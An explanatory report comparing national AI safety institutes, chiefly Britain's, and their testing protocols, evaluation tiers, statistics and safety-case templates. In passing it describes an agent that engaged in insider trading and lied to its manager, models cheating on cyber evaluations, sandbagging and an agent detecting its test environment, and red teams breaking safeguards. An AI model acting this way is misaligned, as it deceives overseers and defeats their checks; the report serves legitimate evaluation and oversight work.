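# How national AI safety institutes set testing protocols and documentation standards, compared across countries

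## What AI safety institutes are and what they produce

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI systems and publishes methods for testing them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Canada, Singapore, South Korea, France and Australia have since set up their own, and the European Union gave similar work to its AI Office. Official names vary, but *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counts the EU's office and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre as AI safety institutes because they have similar purposes and represent their governments at international meetings. Most of these bodies have no power to approve or ban a model.

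The institutes mostly study frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Their main activity is evaluation, which means planned testing of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how well its developer can stop it from doing harm. This work produces testing protocols and documentation standards that others can reuse. A testing protocol is a set of written rules for an evaluation, covering what the evaluator tests, under what conditions, how the scoring works and how often the test runs. A documentation standard sets out what people have agreed must be recorded about a model or a test, and in what form.

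Such rules matter because test results depend heavily on the tester. An evaluator who gives a model clumsy instructions, no tools or little computing time will underestimate what it can do. Specialists use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, listed underestimation by evaluators as a research problem.

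### Regulators, standards bodies and private evaluators

The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Unlike a regulator, the institute cannot compel a company to act, so a developer can hand over a model, read the findings and release the model unchanged. The EU's AI Office is the main exception. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) points out that the office can request information from AI model providers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act.

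Standards bodies write technical rules by agreement among their members. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), private organisations in which national delegations have equal votes. CEN and CENELEC do comparable work for Europe. Fort (2024) notes in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that the members of the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI are mostly general standards organisations without deep expertise in AI. ISO and IEC earn money from their standards, so most are behind a paywall. An AI safety institute, by contrast, employs its own researchers, runs tests itself and does not depend on selling standards.

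Private evaluators do the work most similar to that of the institutes. METR, in Berkeley, tests whether models can act and copy themselves without human help, and Apollo Research, in London, studies deceptive behaviour. Both supplied demonstrations to the British government for its first AI summit, so public and private testing have overlapped from the start. But testing whether a model helps to build a weapon requires some secret information that only governments hold. Araujo and colleagues think government status probably also helps institutes negotiate access, because a company that refuses a voluntary request may face a compulsory one later.

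### From Bletchley to Seoul, and from safety to security

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding. It renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November. Looking back on its first year, the institute wrote that there had been "no playbook" for such a body. The countries at the summit signed a declaration that frontier AI poses particular risks, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Some of them also agreed with leading AI companies that governments and developers should work together on testing the next generation of models. The United States announced its own institute, also in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and has renamed it twice since. Japan followed in February 2024.

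On 21 May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to work towards a network of these institutions. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) assigns the institutes research, testing and guidance. The signatories wanted methods that would work together across borders, and their aims included jointly creating evaluations and adopting international standards. They committed to very little, agreeing that their steps "may include" sharing information about models "as appropriate". The network's later joint testing was also voluntary.

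The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, attributed the new name to the institute's focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

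The institute's stated scope narrowed, although Kyle said that its work would not change and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had been the focus from the start. Chemical, biological and cyber risks had been on the agenda since 2023, but so had biased outputs and discrimination, which the founding paper placed under one of its four priorities for evaluation. The policy research group AI Now (2025) saw the defence partnership as a turn towards the use of frontier AI by the military and security services. Concern about AI systems escaping human control remained after the change. In a written statement to Parliament ten days later (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025), the government accepted that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

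MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the government would abolish the technology ministry, to which the AI Security Institute belonged. The institute now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office.

### Four kinds of test

Evaluations fall into four kinds, depending on whether they measure capability, behaviour, safeguards or application. The AI Safety Institute (2024) published early examples in February 2024, in its first account of how it tests models. The scores are for models that developers have long since surpassed, but the test designs still show clearly how the four kinds differ.

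Capability tests measure what a model can do. The institute put 101 microbiology questions to models dating from 2021 to 2023 and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over those two years. These question sets are quick to run and easy to repeat but shallow, and the institute used them mainly to decide where human experts should look more closely.

A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Apollo Research built a simulated company in which an AI agent (a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of actions by itself) managed a share portfolio. Messages from a "colleague" pressured the agent by warning that the firm might go bankrupt, and another message passed on an insider tip. The agent had information that insider trading was illegal, but it bought the shares in 70% of runs and often lied when its manager asked about the tip. The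 institute warned that nobody could infer from this one staged example how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

Safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, are meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Testers measure how much effort it takes to bypass them. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that users could break a model's safeguards immediately with simple prompting. More elaborate techniques took a couple of hours, and people with fairly low skill could use them.

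An application test examines a model as people will use it in a particular product, with that product's instructions and surroundings. The nearest early example is a study of career advice in which researchers had a model play the user's "friend", as some existing apps do. They gave it profiles of teenagers that differed in sex or in the parents' occupations. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended a career as a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, it did so 13% of the time and mostly suggested becoming a historian. A general question about fairness might well not have revealed this difference. Application tests matter most to companies that build products on somebody else's model.

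Testers need a protocol that settles choices such as the basis for comparison before anyone sees a score, as another study from the same period shows. The institute worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to find out whether language models make cyber-attacks easier for beginners. Experts broke an attack into separate tasks and scored the model on each against the performance of specialists. The study did not compare the results with those of people working without a model, so it could not measure how much the model helped. What the institute calls human uplift evaluations address this by comparing the model's help with that of existing tools such as internet search.

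### Three kinds of document

Institutes and companies record their work in three main forms. A test record describes which version of a model the evaluators tested, how they tested it and what they found. It sometimes includes transcripts, which are full records of what the model wrote and did. A model description is broader and covers the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. It is usually a system card, a report that a company publishes with a new model. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

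If testers get dangerous instructions out of a model in 12 of 100 attempts, the test record gives that figure and the method. The system card lists the figure with the model's other results and may describe a filter the company has added. In a safety case, the company has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and readers can challenge particular steps of the argument. All three documents would be weaker if they left out the number of attempts, and documentation standards exist to prevent such omissions.

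### How a method becomes a duty

A testing method can become more binding as it moves from research to guidance, then to a formal standard, and finally to law. At the research stage, its use is voluntary. For example, the British institute released Inspect, a framework for running evaluations, as open-source software in 2024, and nobody is required to use it. Guidance recommends practices to developers. In July 2024 the US institute published draft guidance on managing the misuse of AI models, which advised developers to list likely threats, set risk thresholds and protect models against theft, but did not legally require them to do so.

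A text becomes a formal standard only when a recognised standards body adopts it through its own procedure. Compliance is usually voluntary, but Fort explains that a standard becomes binding when lawmakers refer to it in regulation. The EU has built this link into its AI Act, under which CEN and CENELEC draft standards to support legal duties, including duties to evaluate models, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents.

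A testing method that an institute publishes may never become a standard. Araujo and colleagues distinguish the development of standards, in which experts identify good practice and write it down, from standard-setting, which turns guidelines into rules that are often enforceable. In 2024 they regarded even NIST's publications as only the beginning of the process, and in Britain the institute left standard-setting to the AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute. Most of what the institutes produce is still research or guidance, the two earliest stages. One reason is that formal standards change slowly, with ISO and IEC typically revising each one every five years. Another is that the science is young. NIST wrote in 2024 that some protocols, including those for red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system fail, might need more work before they could be standardised.

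### Two accounts from 2024

The two academic papers already cited give the fullest early accounts of the institutes' purpose. Araujo and colleagues described the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government bodies with a clear remit for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. In their account, the institutes had three functions (research, standards and cooperation), and evaluations were central to all of them. They saw the narrow remit as a strength because small expert bodies could move fast and avoid political fights.

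Their survey also shows how unequal the starting positions were.

| Jurisdiction | Body in 2024 | Funding then known |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | £100 million until 2030 |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | $10 million for 2024/2025 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Unclear |
| European Union | AI Office | €46.5 million to set up |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set up, in 2022 |
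| Canada | AI Safety Institute | C$50 million |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | Unclear |

By then, only the British institute had published substantial work on actual evaluations. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own, and planned to draw on methods from partners abroad.

The study reports three lines of criticism. Some researchers argued that companies can game evaluations, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a hospital or a school. Others feared that the institutes would duplicate the work of existing standards bodies. Critics also worried that the institutes were too close to industry, since they depended on the goodwill of the companies they tested. The study's answer is that institutes should leave regulation to other agencies and be open about their work. It concedes that a single body with both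 expertise and legal powers might write better rules, which weakens its case for institutes without powers.

Fort examined how the institutes might help write international standards, comparing three groupings by speed, legitimacy and expertise. The Seoul signatories would be quick and expert, which would suit them to setting common safety thresholds, but countries outside the group, especially China, might reject the result. A forum that joined the United States and China would be slower and somewhat more legitimate, and could agree on incident response plans. The ISO/IEC committee has the broadest membership but is the slowest, and she thought it best suited to developing shared terminology. Institutes could take part there only as advisers, because each country has a single seat, usually held by its national standards body.

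Fort acknowledged that most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff to set standards themselves. Both papers rely more on plans than on results. They are also not independent, since Fort co-wrote the first-wave study.

### Where the institutes differ

Concern about duplication has become more pressing in 2026. In an opinion piece for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, Marta Granados Hernández warns that companies could face a patchwork of competing tests and standards. How serious that is depends on how much the institutes differ in their legal basis, funding, access to unreleased models, the parties their rules bind, and what they publish.

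An institute's access to models is closely tied to its legal basis. The EU's AI Office has a legal guarantee of access, whereas most institutes rely on agreements that a company can decline. In 2024 journalists reported that some companies had failed to give the British institute early access, a claim the institute denied. Variengien and Martinet stress that the depth of access also matters. An outside tester who can examine a model's internal workings, or a version from before the developer tuned its behaviour, can learn much more about what the model can do than one who can only send prompts and read the answers. Whether an institute has the staff to use such access depends on its funding, because it competes for engineers with companies that pay far more.

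The rules range from research papers, which bind nobody, to laws, which bind every company they cover. It is harder to judge from outside how much an institute publishes. The British institute has given away its testing software, and CEPA praises its openness. But the institute said in 2024 that it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests, and that it would publish only selected results. An outsider can therefore run the same software without knowing exactly which tests a given model faced.

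## The United Kingdom: how a frontier model is tested

The AI Security Institute described its working method in October 2024 and has been adding tools, protocols and corrections since. How much the method can achieve also depends on the institute's budget, whom it can hire and which models companies let it access.

### Budget, staff and legal standing

The Cabinet Office has been the institute's parent department since July 2026. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, it also leads on AI strategy and on the use of AI across the civil service, so the same department is responsible for both testing and promoting AI.

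The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year. In June 2025 Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported a £240 million allocation to the institute, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported another £120 million in October 2026. The US centre was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. At that article's exchange rate, the British annual budget is nearly nine times as large. The institute has more than 100 technical staff. Those below the senior leadership earn up to £145,000, and many turned down far higher pay at AI companies.

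No law obliges a company to cooperate. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the AI Security Institute would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, and she announced no new powers. Parliament also oversees the institute only loosely. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee of the House of Commons complained that it had only just received a reply to its July request for a meeting.

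### Access by agreement

Companies let the institute test their models under voluntary agreements. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI reported such collaborations with the British institute and the US centre in October 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* also lists a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. A partnership with Microsoft followed in May 2026, covering tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

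A minister told the Commons in May 2026 that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, according to the debate record at Westminster Brief. "Engaged" could mean anything from a conversation to a full test. The clearest example of real access is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws. The Star reports that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that such access has been under threat and depends on the companies' goodwill.

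Accounts differ on how much access the AI Security Institute has. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies explain how they test and protect a model but not how they train it.

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together, share research and access, and exchange staff. They published their first joint pre-deployment evaluations later that year, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so the institutes could have tested it without its developer's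 consent.

### Choosing a model and a threat

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) gives the fullest account of the method. The institute first chooses a model to evaluate, looking for ones likely to match or surpass the best existing models. Since nobody can know this before testing, it uses the amount of computing used in training as a rough guide, and accepts that this could miss other risky systems. Ideally it would also test a model at several points, such as when the model overtakes earlier ones during training, when the developer adds tools such as web search, and when outsiders find new ways to get more out of it. New tools and techniques can make a test result out of date even if the model itself stays the same.

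Next, the team works out how the model could contribute to harm, which the institute calls risk modelling. For an attack on critical infrastructure, the team has to decide who the attacker is, what steps the attack involves and which of them AI might make easier. If the attacker is a beginner, the test prompts should read like a beginner's, and testers can copy them from recorded conversations with beginners. The tasks also have to cover every step of the attack, because the institute found that a model's performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity. When an ability is too dangerous to test directly, testers use a harmless substitute task and ask specialists to confirm that success on it is evidence of the real danger.

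The institute wants to decide in advance which scores would show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that should trigger protective action. In 2024 this was still a long-term aim.

### Designing the tasks

For cyber tests, the institute extensively uses "capture the flag" challenges. An AI agent has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system, and a program can check whether it succeeded. Human experts also probe models by hand. They either take a model through the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or give it a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far it gets.

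Manual work is slow, so the institute planned three tiers of testing, with worrying results in one tier leading to the next.

| Tier | Methods | When used | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas | To spot possible concerns quickly | A few days; 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2, standard | Tailored elicitation, new attack strategies, some expert probing | When tier 1 suggests a relevant jump in ability | 1–2 weeks |
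| 3, elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes studies with human participants | After a large jump or worrying tier 2 results | Several weeks |

The institute called this system a pilot and an "ideal end state". Its weak point is the first tier, because if a quick test misses a dangerous ability, nobody orders the slower tests that might have found it. The institute listed such false negatives as an open scientific problem.

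A score also needs a baseline, such as the performance of people or other models on the same tasks. If the baseline comes from people, the designers must decide how skilled the participants should be, how long they get, whether they may use the internet and whether they have an incentive to try hard.

Before the institute receives the model, staff write down the methods, baselines and scoring rules, and draft the report with the kinds of headline claim they expect to make. This practice, which scientists call preregistration, saves time when a release is imminent and makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming measure after seeing the results. Staff leave the final prompts and settings open because they can only tune them once they have the model.

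### Drawing out a model's full ability

To measure what a model can do, the institute asks for a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, in addition to the version the public will use. It also asks to be able to switch off other safeguards and train the model further, to talk to the company's own testers, and to see their results. It seeks guarantees that the company will not log the tests, because the logs would show the company what the tests contain.

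Testers then try different prompts and settings, train the model on similar tasks and build scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, such as internet access, and feeds the results back to it. The institute conceded in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker could.

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose that testers try 20 prompts on the same ten tasks, that the model solves half of such tasks on average, and that the prompt makes no difference. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one prompt scores eight or more out of ten is about two in three. Reporting that score would overstate the model's ability, because the score is due to luck. To avoid this, the institute develops prompts on one set of tasks and measures the result on another, which is standard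 practice in machine learning.

In July 2025 the AI Security Institute published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which it presented as a way to calibrate risk assessments. The protocol treats elicitation as an experiment in its own right. This matters when comparing two models, because a gap between them may only reflect that testers spent much longer tuning one than the other.

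Better prompts may not help if a model deliberately underperforms, a behaviour known as sandbagging. In December 2025 the institute reported on an exercise comparing ten methods of detecting it. To sandbag, a model would first have to recognise that it was being tested, and an experiment in April 2026 suggests that this may not be hard. Staff placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

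### Runs, scores and reports

The same model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so testers run each task more than once. A program can check a flag or a multiple-choice answer. For open questions, human experts write a marking guide and a second AI model applies it. Before relying on that second model, the institute compares its marks with those of human experts. Models can earn partial credit on long tasks, so testers can see whether a model that never finishes is getting closer.

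Testers read transcripts to learn how a model succeeded or why it failed, which a score does not show. An agent can produce far more text than a person can read, so the institute has released two open-source tools to help. Inspect Scout analyses transcripts, and the institute published a step-by-step guide to it in early 2026. Transect, released in October 2026, lets evaluators follow an agent's work, pick out the parts that need a closer look and check their interpretation against the original record.

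The developer receives the findings and can act on them. According to The Star, the institute's red team broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got it to give hacking advice. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the newspaper that companies try to fix such problems and report back. The institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. It shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders can rarely check whether a fix worked.

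### Inspect and the Engineering Playbook

The institute writes its tests in Inspect, the software framework it made public in 2024. Researchers can use Inspect to set up tests with several steps, repeat and score them, compare models and keep detailed logs. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations in areas such as coding, reasoning and general knowledge.

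Other testers have adopted Inspect. According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, published in June 2026, Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own framework. METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect, and other government institutions use it too. These examples come from the institute itself, though METR's appears as a signed quotation from one of its engineers. They are good evidence that the institute has changed how others work, but not that testers now use the same protocol, since two teams can run the same Inspect task with different prompts and computing budgets and get different scores.

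The Engineering Playbook covers what a team needs around that software. It has five layers:

- Evaluate is the testing framework itself, designed to make results reproducible and comparable between companies' models.
- Isolate covers how to run tests safely, with containment that matches the risk.
- Connect manages the link to the companies whose models the researchers use, so that an organisation can audit requests and control costs.
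- Run is the researcher's workplace, with its machines, data and computing power.
- Scale explains how to run the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

Teams can adopt one layer or use all five as a blueprint for their own institute. The institute calls the Playbook a snapshot of current practice and intends to update it. In July 2026, agents in one of the institute's own tests targeted real websites, according to Eastern Eye. The incident suggested that the Isolate layer needed the most work.

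### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

Capture-the-flag challenges mostly test single skills, whereas a real intrusion takes many steps in sequence. To test whether an agent can carry out such a sequence, the institute built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for the agent to attack. One represents a company network. Attacking it requires 32 steps and would usually take a skilled human about 20 hours.

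In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, which the AI Security Institute described as a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. In May a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) completed it in 6 of 10. Soon after the April result, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to solve one of the institute's simulations from start to finish.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate, so the newer checkpoint may not really have performed better. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. The method used to calculate it captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. For small numbers of runs, they often use the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end of the interval is the success rate at which 3 or more successes would have a 2.5% probability.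 The upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would have that probability.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 (hypothetical) | 0% | 0–31% |
| 3 of 10 (April 2026) | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 (May 2026) | 60% | 26–88% |
| 30 of 100 (hypothetical) | 30% | 21–40% |
| 60 of 100 (hypothetical) | 60% | 50–70% |

The April and May intervals overlap widely. If both versions had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 37% of comparisons (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). The newer version may well be better, but twenty runs are too few to establish it. With 100 runs each and the same success rates, the intervals would no longer overlap.

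One genuine success in ten runs shows that a model can do a task, but ten failures are much weaker evidence that it cannot. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten runs in about 6% of such tests. Missing a capability is the more dangerous mistake for a safety decision, because it could reassure people about a model that can carry out the attack.

Small differences in reliability also matter more in long attacks. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the run, a model would need to succeed at about 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its runs, and at about 98.4% to finish 60%. This is a simplification because real agents can recover from some mistakes, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability could double the number of completed attacks. It also shows why partial credit gives earlier warning than a count of complete successes.

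Extra runs cost money, and the institute has released a tool called optstop that continues tests whose results are still uncertain and stops those with precise or stable estimates. However, more runs cannot show how a model would do against a real company whose staff might notice the intruder.

### Computing budgets and cheating

The interval calculation also assumes that each run measured what it was meant to measure. In July 2026, the institute published two findings that cast doubt on this.

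The AI Security Institute raised the limits that evaluators normally place on how much computing an agent may use. It found that this changed the agents' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress. Earlier in 2026, the institute and the security company Irregular had found that agents succeeded more often on cyber tasks when they had larger budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's advice to read any estimate of cyber risk together with the budget behind it. The institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

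On the 32-step attack, an agent that runs out of budget at step 25 counts as a failure, just like one that gets stuck. A result of "3 of 10" is therefore specific to the budget used. If testers gave last year's model a small budget and this year's a large one, part of the apparent progress would come from the larger budget. Also in July 2026, the institute estimated that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform similarly on cyber tasks to closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap could also change with a different budget.

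The institute also found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating generally means getting credit for a task without doing the work the task is meant to measure. Automatic scoring can miss this when the program checks only for the flag and not how the agent got it. The models did not necessarily cheat in every run, and the institute did not withdraw its cyber results. But reviewers now need to check the transcript of a successful run before counting it as evidence of skill. If they rejected one of three successes in ten runs, the observed rate would fall from 30% to 20% and the interval would shift to about 3–56%.

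A tight computing budget makes a model appear less capable than it is, while undetected cheating makes it appear more capable. Repeating the test makes the result more precise but does not remove either error. A useful test record therefore has to include the computing limit and how testers checked the successes, as well as the score. Cheating also shows what a model will do to reach a goal when nobody has told it to break the rules.

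### What the tests can vouch for

In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that the British approach did not give appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. The research institute wanted AI systems to be tested with each sector's regulators in the settings where people use them, and it wanted legal powers to replace voluntary access.

The AI Security Institute agreed with part of this five months later, writing that the science was "too nascent" for independent tests to serve as certification. Its stated aims were to check companies' claims, help them improve their safeguards, advance the science of testing and keep the government informed. A short test can serve those aims. The six-hour attack on ChatGPT's safeguards, for example, found a weakness that OpenAI could then work on. If the red team had found nothing in six hours, that would not have shown that the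 safeguards were sound, so short tests are much better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. The institute has asked companies for more time, and has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar version of a model.

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute's work but concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that the MPs want a separate regulator with legal powers to require independent checks of safety claims and to delay or prohibit a release, while the institute supplies technical evidence.

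That division of labour would let the institute keep working closely with developers while another body handled enforcement. It would also make the test results matter more. If a regulator blocked a release because of 3 successes in 10 runs, the company would probably dispute the sample size, the budget and the scoring. For now, companies face no such regulator. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street statement of 1 December 2026, the prime minister asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

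## The United Kingdom: templates for arguing and recording that a model is safe

A test result alone does not show whether a model is safe enough to release. Someone also has to explain why three successes in ten attempts at a simulated attack, or none, makes the risk to real organisations acceptable or unacceptable. In August 2024 the AI Security Institute announced a series of projects on how to set out this explanation as a safety case. It began with the risk of people losing control of models more advanced than any that existed then. Its later templates also cover cyber-attacks and other misuse.

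### What a safety case has to show

Safety cases come from industries where failure can kill people or destroy property. Britain's nuclear industry was the first to introduce them formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). AI researchers often use a definition from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does. The standard defines a safety case as an argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

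A safety case covers a model only for a particular application and environment. A case for a chatbot that only answers questions does not cover the same model once its developer lets it run commands on a computer. In the older industries, engineers start the document when development begins and maintain it until they decommission the system. They often draw the argument as a diagram, and they assess how confident they are in it. An AI developer following the same practice would have to keep revising its case after release.

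Developers have two main ways to argue that a model is safe. In an inability case, they argue that the model is not capable enough to cause a given harm. In a control case, they accept that the model has dangerous capabilities and argue that safeguards prevent people from misusing them. The inability case is simpler because it does not depend on any safeguard working.

### The inability template, with an example

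In November 2024, researchers at the institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI published a template for an inability case about cyber-attacks. The template, *Safety case template for frontier AI*, uses a method called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, evidence is material such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

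The developer starts with the main claim that the model's cyber capabilities pose no unacceptable risk. The developer then identifies risk models, chooses harmless substitutes (proxy tasks) for each one and sets the test conditions, as the institute does in its own tests. Finally, the developer connects the results to the main claim.

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI model that can run commands on a computer. In one of the developer's risk models, a beginner uses the AI to break into a water company's network. The table uses invented details to show what this branch of the argument might contain and where it could fail.

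| Part | What the developer writes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Public release creates no unacceptable cyber risk | Nobody has agreed what "unacceptable" means |
| Risk model | A beginner attacks a water company | The likelier attacker is a skilled group that wants to work faster |
| Sub-claim | The model cannot carry out the break-in for the beginner | The beginner needs help with only one difficult step |
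| Proxy task | An agent attacks a simulated network with weak defences | The simulation requires a skill that the real attack does not |
| Test conditions | Refusals switched off, tuned prompts, a large computing budget | Attackers build a better agent or spend more |
| Result | No successes in 20 runs | There were too few runs, or the model underperformed deliberately |

The proxy task must be no harder than the real attack. If a model cannot break into a poorly defended network, it probably cannot break into a well-defended one either. But a model could fail a simulation that is harder than the real attack in some respect and still be able to break into the real network.

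Twenty failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the 95% interval for 0 successes in 20 runs, calculated with the exact method from the previous section, goes from 0% to about 17%. If the developer had promised a success rate below 5%, it would need at least 72 runs with no successes to bring the top of the interval under that limit. Even a very low rate might be unacceptable for a widely used model, because 1,000 attempts with a 1% chance of success would produce ten break-ins on average. The acceptable rate therefore depends on how many people will try, which no test of the model can measure.

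Doubts about the different parts also add up. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the risk model, the proxy task, the test conditions and the result, and these judgements are independent, the chance that all four are sound is about 66%. More test runs would increase confidence in the result but not in the other three. A full safety case would need a branch like this for every serious risk model, and one mistake, such as poor elicitation, could weaken several branches.

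The template is presented as a proof of concept with uncertain details. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), published a month earlier, sketches a similar argument for a model on general release. It divides the main claim into "red lines", levels of dangerous capability that the developer must show the model has not reached. It does not claim that a case with this structure would be sufficient or sound, even for near-future models. These papers explain how to lay out an inability argument, but they do not show that anyone has made a convincing one for a real model.

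Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. After Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at the 32-step attack, Anthropic could not claim that the model was incapable of it, so a safety case for a model like that has to rest on safeguards.

### Arguing that safeguards work

In February 2025 the institute proposed principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. A developer following them describes its requirements, its safeguards, its evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, and its plan for reviewing them after release.

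The requirements determine what counts as failure. "The model refuses harmful requests" is too vague to test. A testable requirement might be that a skilled tester needs at least 40 hours to get working attack code from the model. The institute's red team broke ChatGPT's safeguards in six hours, which would fail this hypothetical requirement. Without a stated requirement, the developer and its critics could disagree about whether six hours was good or bad and have no agreed way to settle it.

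The developer then has to say which safeguards are meant to meet the requirement. It might rely on trained refusals, a filter that checks the model's answers, and a team that closes suspicious accounts. The evidence should cover these measures together as well as individually, because one trick could defeat both the refusals and the filter. The plan for later review needs a date for the next test and a list of events that would bring it forward, such as the publication of an attack method.

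In May 2025 the institute published a worked example of how such evidence could support a decision. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* sketches an argument that a model's safeguards keep the risk of a hypothetical large-scale harm below a chosen threshold. The developer divides a broad claim into smaller claims that it can test, guided by expert review and an analysis of likely attackers. It has to show that the remaining risk is low enough, even if some people get past the safeguards.

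The argument must also hold after release. In the example, the developer has one month to notice a rising risk and change the deployment before the risk crosses the threshold. The paper describes the month as an arbitrary placeholder for a conservative estimate of the time a developer would need.

The longer a developer's reaction time, the earlier it must act. Suppose the threshold is one successful serious misuse a year, and the developer's current estimate is 0.6, rising by 0.1 each month as users share tricks. A developer that needs one month to respond must act by the time its estimate reaches 0.9, whereas one that needs three months must act at 0.7, only a month from now.

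This approach works best when risk rises gradually. In February 2026 the institute described an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks, prompts that bypass safeguards across many different requests. The method worked against the best-defended systems. If such a method raised the developer's risk estimate from 0.6 to 1.2 overnight, the risk would exceed the threshold before the developer could respond. A cautious developer would therefore keep its estimate far enough below the threshold to allow for sudden jumps.

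In September 2025 the institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored whether software companies' methods for handling reports of security flaws could also work for AI safeguards. Outsiders who find a way around a safeguard would then have somewhere to report it, and their reports would give early warning of the weakness.

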